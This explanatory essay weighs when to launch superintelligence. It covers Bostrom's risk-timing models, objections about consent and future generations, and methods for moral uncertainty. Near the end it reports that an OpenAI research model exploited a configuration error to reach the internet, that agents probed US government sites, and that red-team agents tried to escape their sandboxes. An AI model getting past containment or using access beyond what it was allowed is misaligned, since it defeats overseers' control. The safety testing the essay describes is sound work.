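Risk aversion accounts for the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. In his moderate case, which he bases on research in health economics, doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would need at least a 60% chance of winning to accept the bet. This degree of risk aversion lengthens the wait in the example from 1.6 to 4.0 years. It has much less effect on the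 undiscounted now-or-never choice, where the tolerable risk falls only from 97% to about 93%.

A treatment for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence could justify a far longer wait. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would expose them to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. It could then make sense to spend those 50 years on safety research, because most people would still be alive at the end.

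One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is in the next few decades, although it is the main alternative way of saving the same people. This omission matters because a 30-year-old with a good chance of benefiting from ordinary longevity research has much less reason to gamble on an early launch than the basic model implies. Other commenters proposed preserving the brains of people who die so that later technology might revive them. Bostrom replied that existing methods might already work, but that hardly anyone uses them and the social obstacles seemed formidable. He thought people would adopt longevity medicine more readily, though progress had been slow and treatments might be too expensive for most of the world.

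### Different dates for different people

No single launch date is best for everyone now alive. In the basic model, at a 30% risk, a person with 20 years left should want an immediate launch, because waiting helps them only if the risk exceeds 33%. Someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait 7.9 years, and someone with 80 years left should prefer to wait 10.5 years.

The conflict between old and young is probably sharper than in the model, which exaggerates the chance of dying young. A teenager who was sure of living another 60 years, and cared only about length of life, would be right to wait through most of those years while the launch became safer, but a person with terminal cancer cannot wait at all.

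Bostrom argues that people who are poor or miserable should also favor an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Many people think policy should give extra weight to the worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Giving them that weight would generally bring the launch forward, because the sick and the old are among the worst off and have the least time to wait. People in poor countries also have somewhat fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

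How much weight the old should get depends on what makes a lifespan fortunate. Bostrom considers four measures:

- The years a person has left. The old are worse off, which favors an earlier launch.
- The years a person has already had. The young are worse off, which favors a later one.
- The total length of a person's life. In rich countries this favors an earlier launch, because medical progress will probably let the young live longer than most of today's old people.
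- Whether a person reaches a full lifespan of about 70 years, after which extra years add little. This favors a much later launch, since the young could lose a full life and the old would gain little.

He rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim just because they have lived less so far.

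He also rejects the fourth, which he calls the "full cup" view, because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness that superintelligence might remove. Even under present conditions, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that life keeps its value after 80, but it doesn't show that those patients would accept a substantial risk to their grandchildren's lives to gain centuries more.

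### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then examine the system itself and use its abilities to help with the safety work. Until then, they have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over.

A simple case shows why this favors a short pause. Suppose a system is ready today with a launch risk of 30%. A year of intensive study would cut that risk by 70%, to 9%, and after that the remaining risk would fall by only 10% a year. People now alive should wait the full first year, because the risk is falling much faster than they are dying. They should then launch, because 9% is well below the 19% at which further waiting stops being worthwhile. On the impersonal calculation, humanity should also wait the first year, but with c at 0.05 it should then wait another 18 years.

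In most of the scenarios Bostrom models, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He summarizes the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". As many people die during a delay before the system is ready as during an equally long delay afterwards, but the earlier delay improves safety less. It can therefore be best to speed up development and pause once the system is ready.

In another model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is. They start out considering seven levels of risk equally likely, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. Before any further safety work, a pass would lower the average to 20% and a failure would raise it to 80%. Repeated tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best policy is usually to launch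 within a year or two if the results are good and to wait longer if they are bad. The tests help only if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on a failure.

The strategy also requires someone to be able to stop. One commenter compared it to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last moment. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead for safety work, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the current lead, whoever holds it, is a few months. Racing towards readiness could shrink that lead further and leave no time for the pause.

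A longer pause would need government action or an international agreement. Bostrom notes that even if neither became a permanent ban, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer another delay, and their successors may too. He also warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would do more good.

The model sets a level of risk at which to launch. That level stays the same while the actual risk keeps falling towards it, so the delay will end as long as safety work continues. A commenter had suspected that the model would lead to endless delay, because if the recommended wait is three years now, and next year's population also has an average of 40 years left, the recommended wait might be three years again.

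### Whether living people would accept the bargain

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes the paper for considering almost only the wellbeing of people now alive. He expects that ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a 1,000-year life. He thinks it is paternalistic to dismiss their answer as confusion about their own interests, and indefensible when doing so means taking a large risk of killing everyone. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and finds it shockingly elitist that the paper never mentions consent.

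The demand for consent is especially strong if the benefits are unequal. Several commenters doubted that everyone would get the treatment. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the best wait in the basic model would grow only from 4.3 to 6.6 years. The other nine would share the risk of extinction and gain no years, so a launch can look best on average even when most people have good reason to refuse it.

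Some possible outcomes are also worse than death. Some commenters feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence would keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose half of failed launches killed everyone and the other half led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good. The highest tolerable risk in the now-or-never choice would then fall from 97% to 65%, and the best wait would double to about eight years.

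Another objection is based on a footnote in which Bostrom says launch risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance of killing everyone then counts the same as killing 97% of people for certain. A commenter pointed out that, under the first model, it would therefore be right to launch even if this killed 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. In the 4.3-year example, launching at a 19% risk is equivalent to sacrificing about 1.6 billion people.

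Bostrom replied that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that it would be highly misleading to read 97% as an acceptable risk. His later models include other considerations but still leave out much that matters. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are the same. Killing at random would also produce very unequal outcomes, even if everyone's chances were equal beforehand.

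The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the launch in the timing model comes while the risk is still 32%. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the sacrifice to the gamble, because survivors could carry on civilization. Parfit's comparison applies here too, since a sum of life-years treats a one-in-five chance of extinction like a survivable catastrophe that kills a fifth of humanity. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing doesn't help much, because a developer who knowingly launches a system with a 19% chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology progress.

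People now alive also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom's paper finds that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This reasoning covers relatives who are already alive, whose lives the model counts anyway, but not the wish that one's family, or humanity, should continue. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of extinction risk and impatience, points out that people who are not purely selfish can partly make up for their own mortality by having children. Extinction removes that option, so a person may reasonably fear it more than an ordinary death at the same age.

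In the online discussion, Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate, impersonal analysis. A critic replied that this wish is itself a preference of living people, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Governments also plan for nuclear waste that will last for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens, so concern for those citizens describes their behavior better than equal concern for all possible future people. Both can be right, since people can care about humanity's survival without giving every future life full weight.

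Even a modest concern for future generations has a large effect on the launch date. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect them. In the basic example, this extends the best wait from 4.3 to almost 15 years and cuts launch risk from 19% to 7%. Giving up just 1% would allow a wait of about seven years, with a risk of 15%.

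## Deciding when both accounts carry weight

In the running example, launch risk starts at 30% and falls by 10% a year. People now alive do best if superintelligence launches after 4.3 years, and the long-term future does best if it launches after 30 years. Someone who thinks either account might be right still has to choose one date.

The simplest rule is to follow whichever account seems more likely. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the result depends on how we divide views into separate theories. Suppose someone gives the impersonal view a 40% chance of being right and splits the other 60% equally among three person-affecting views. Under the rule, this person would follow the impersonal view, because each of the others has only 20%, despite thinking it is probably wrong. The rule also takes no account of how much is at stake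 under each view, which the table shows for the example with c at 0.05.

| Wait before launch | Life expectancy of people now alive | Expected value of the future, as a share of certain success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 980 years | 70% |
| 4.3 years | 1,016 years | 80% |
| 11 years | 967 years | 89% |
| 30 years | 671 years | 94% |

### Adding up expected value

One method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. We score each option on each view, weight each score by the probability that the view is right, and choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this method in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

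If we wait 30 years instead of 4.3, people now alive lose an average of 345 years of life each, or about 2.8 trillion life-years altogether, but the expected value of the future rises by 14 percentage points. If eight billion people are alive throughout a billion-year future, that gain is about 10^18 life-years, roughly 400,000 times the loss. Someone who gave the impersonal view only one chance in a thousand of being right should therefore wait almost the full 30 years.

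Newberry and Ord call this problem fanaticism. A theory on which the stakes are enormous can determine a decision even when hardly anyone believes it. Their example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. A tiny credence in it could end up governing most of a person's life.

Defenders can reply that many philosophers think the impersonal view, unlike the insect theory, has a good chance of being right. They can add that the alternatives have serious faults. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty over facts is either reckless about tiny chances of huge stakes, too timid about them, or inconsistent in how it ranks options from one choice to the next. These replies make fanaticism easier to tolerate but don't remove it, because under the same method an unlikely view on which the future is vastly larger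 and mostly bad would determine the decision.

The calculation also assumes that a life-year has the same weight on both accounts, and philosophers have no agreed way to compare values across theories. The comparison is easier here than usual because both accounts are about human lives, and the impersonal one includes more of them. Someone could still hold that living people's claims are much stronger on a person-affecting view than on an impersonal one. If the two accounts are equally likely, those claims would have to be about 400,000 times stronger to make a 4.3-year delay better than a 30-year one.

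### Putting the accounts on the same scale

A second method rescales each view's values so that neither view dominates just because its numbers are larger. For example, we can give each view's best option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. If we consider waits of up to 30 years, launching after 4.3 years scores 1 for people now alive and about 0.42 on the impersonal view.

With equal credence in the two accounts, the best wait is about 11 years, by which time launch risk has fallen to 10%. It is about 7 years for someone who gives the impersonal view a 25% chance of being right, and 17 years for someone who gives it 75%. The best wait now depends heavily on credence, which hardly mattered when we added up life-years.

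Newberry and Ord report that Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compared ways of rescaling and preferred one that gives each view's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. In the example, this method makes little difference, and with equal credence in each view the best wait is nearly 12 years.

Rescaling has the awkward consequence that adding a bad option can change which option comes out best. Suppose a wait of 100 years is also possible. It is a bad choice on both accounts, but it is so bad for people now alive that their losses from the other options become small after rescaling. Under the rule that sets the best and worst options to 1 and 0, adding the 100-year wait moves the best wait from 11 years to 16.

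One reply is to set each view's scale once, over all the choices a person might ever face, so that adding an option to one decision barely changes the scale. This would make the method more consistent but almost impossible to apply. For a choice about AI, a practical substitute is to agree on the realistic options before calculating anything, though people who want a particular answer will then argue over which options to include.

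### A moral parliament

The third method replaces the calculation with bargaining. We imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and we do what the parliament would decide. Bostrom (2009) published an early sketch of this method, which he called a metaphor that was probably not exactly correct.

In Newberry and Ord's preferred version, delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Believing in the lottery gives even a large majority a reason to compromise, because otherwise the minority's favorite might be drawn.

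If the two sides had equal delegations and refused to compromise, a coin flip would decide between waiting 4.3 years and waiting 30. People now alive could then expect 844 years of life, and the expected value of the future would be 87% of its value if success were certain. An 11-year wait is better on both counts, as is any wait between about 10 and 19 years. Even if the impersonal view had only a tenth of the delegates, both sides would prefer any wait between about 5 and 10 years to the resulting lottery.

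Delegates can also trade votes on different issues. Those who represent the long-term future lose almost nothing by supporting research on ageing, and a treatment that halved mortality would lengthen the AI delay that is best for people now alive from 4.3 years to 10.5. Both delegations would benefit if the long-term delegates supported that research in exchange for a longer delay.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament can rank options in a circle. Suppose three equal groups of delegates are choosing among an immediate launch, a 5-year wait and a 30-year wait. The first group prefers them in that order. The second prefers 5 years, then 30, then an immediate launch. The third prefers 30 years, then an immediate launch, and ranks 5 years last because it expects a brief pause to start a race and achieve little. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer launching now to waiting 5 years,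 two-thirds prefer waiting 5 years to waiting 30, and two-thirds prefer waiting 30 years to launching now.

Deciding everything in one session would avoid such inconsistencies between separate decisions, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord think avoiding fanaticism almost necessarily involves some inconsistency. They also concede that the parliament's rules are incomplete, and that completing them might be as hard as designing an ideal government. The method is therefore better at finding compromises than at identifying an exact date.

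### Where the accounts already agree

In many situations the two accounts agree, so none of these methods is necessary. The formulas in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and Bostrom's timing paper each give a level of launch risk below which waiting stops being worthwhile. Both accounts favor waiting if the actual risk is above both levels, and launching if it is below both.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Impersonal account launches below | Present-generation account launches below |
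| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | any risk short of certain failure | 97% |
| 2% | 7% | 54% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 5% |

When launch risk is very high and falling steadily, a long wait is best on both accounts. If the risk starts at 75% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 13 years for people now alive and 39 years on the impersonal account, so the two accounts conflict only after the first 13 years.

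If waiting makes AI no safer and only superintelligence can end the dangers humanity already faces, both accounts favor launching it at almost any risk.

Both accounts also favor preventing wars and pandemics, because this saves people now alive and protects the long-term future. Even ordinary government cost-benefit analysis supports many of these measures. Prevention makes delaying AI less dangerous too. If the example catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, eliminating that risk would lengthen the best wait from 1.7 years to 4.3 for people now alive, and from 30 years to 34 on the impersonal account.

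### Why a short pause can suit both

Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest once a system is ready. In the earlier example, a year of study at that point cuts launch risk from 30% to 9%. This raises the life expectancy of people now alive from 980 years to about 1,240, and raises the expected value of the future from 70% to 91% of what it would be if success were certain.

The accounts diverge once the burst ends and risk falls by only 10% a year. On the impersonal account, it would then be best to wait another 18 years, which would raise the future's expected value from 91% to 96%. That wait would cut the life expectancy of people now alive by 30%, to about 870 years. The first year of waiting provides about four-fifths of the total possible gain on the impersonal account, so someone who takes both accounts seriously has good reason to insist on the short pause but much less reason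 to insist on the long one.

This argument holds only if the burst of progress happens. If safety improves at a steady 10% a year, a one-year pause reduces the risk only from 30% to 27%, and most of the impersonal gain comes later.

### Two delays from 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

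The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, proposes a much longer delay. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. Axios' *First look* describes the plan as a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries advance gradually instead of racing in secret.

The table compares the two delays, again starting from a launch risk of 30%. It assumes that each delay postpones a protective superintelligence by its full length.

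| | OpenAI's pause | *AI 2040* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 11 days | 10 years |
| Deaths from all causes meanwhile | 1.9 million | 620 million |
| Share of a billion-year future lost to delay alone | 3 × 10^-11 | 10^-8 |
| Share lost to background dangers at 0.15% a year | 0.005% | 1.5% |
| Fall in launch risk that justifies it, impersonal account | 0.003 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
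| Fall in launch risk that justifies it, present-generation account | 0.01 to 0.05 percentage points | 5 to 19 percentage points |

The lower figures in the last row use the current death rate of about 0.8% a year, and the higher ones use Bostrom's 2.5%. The true value for a ten-year delay lies in between.

About 170,000 people die each day with or without a pause. Those deaths count against a pause only if it delays AI by as long as the pause lasts and AI would have prevented them. An 11-day halt at one company might not postpone superintelligence at all, since its rivals can keep working. If it did postpone a cure for ageing by 11 days, the additional deaths would occur in the last 11 days before the cure, perhaps many years from now, rather than in September 2026.

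OpenAI's pause had a good chance of being worthwhile on both accounts. Reuters reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and that it fixed previously unknown flaws the agents found. Nobody has measured how much this reduced the risk of a disastrous launch, but a reduction of a twentieth of a percentage point would have been enough to make the pause worthwhile even on the less patient account.

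The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, and the company expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). If it paused for 11 days every three months, it would lose about 12% of its training time, and each pause would have to produce its own safety benefit.

Whether the accounts agree on the ten-year delay depends on how fast safety improves. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, it drops from 30% to 11%, which reduces the expected deaths from a failed launch by about 1.5 billion. During the delay, 620 million people die, of whom a launch in 2030 with a 70% chance of success would have saved at most about 430 million in expectation. By this count, the delay benefits people now alive. Measured in life-years, with Bostrom's higher mortality rate, the delay is roughly as good for them as launching at once. If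 the risk falls by only 2% a year, the reduction is about five percentage points. That is enough to justify the delay on the impersonal account but barely enough for people now alive, even at today's death rate.

Medicine would probably improve during those ten years. Rodriguez and Cox describe a slowdown in which the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. If AI short of superintelligence prevented many deaths from disease in that period, the delay would cause fewer deaths than the table indicates.

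In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, some readers preferred a delay of more than 25 years. One of the scenario's authors called that a serious proposal that might be better than the ten-year plan. The longer delay is better on one account and worse on the other. In the running example, waiting 25 years instead of ten raises the future's expected value from 88% to 94% of the value of certain success, but lowers the life expectancy of people now alive from 979 years to about 750. Around 1.6 billion people would die during the 25 years.

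Other proposals set a condition for continuing instead of a date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. People would keep access to current AI applications that are safe. Taken literally, that condition could be too strict under either account. If launch risk fell by 10% a year, it would take 57 years to fall from 30% to 0.1%, nearly twice the best wait under the impersonal account.

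OpenAI's leaders made a more flexible proposal at the end of November. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Shared limits could make short pauses easier to accept for a developer that fears losing its lead. But the proposal does not specify the limits or how to pass them, and the two accounts imply very different standards.
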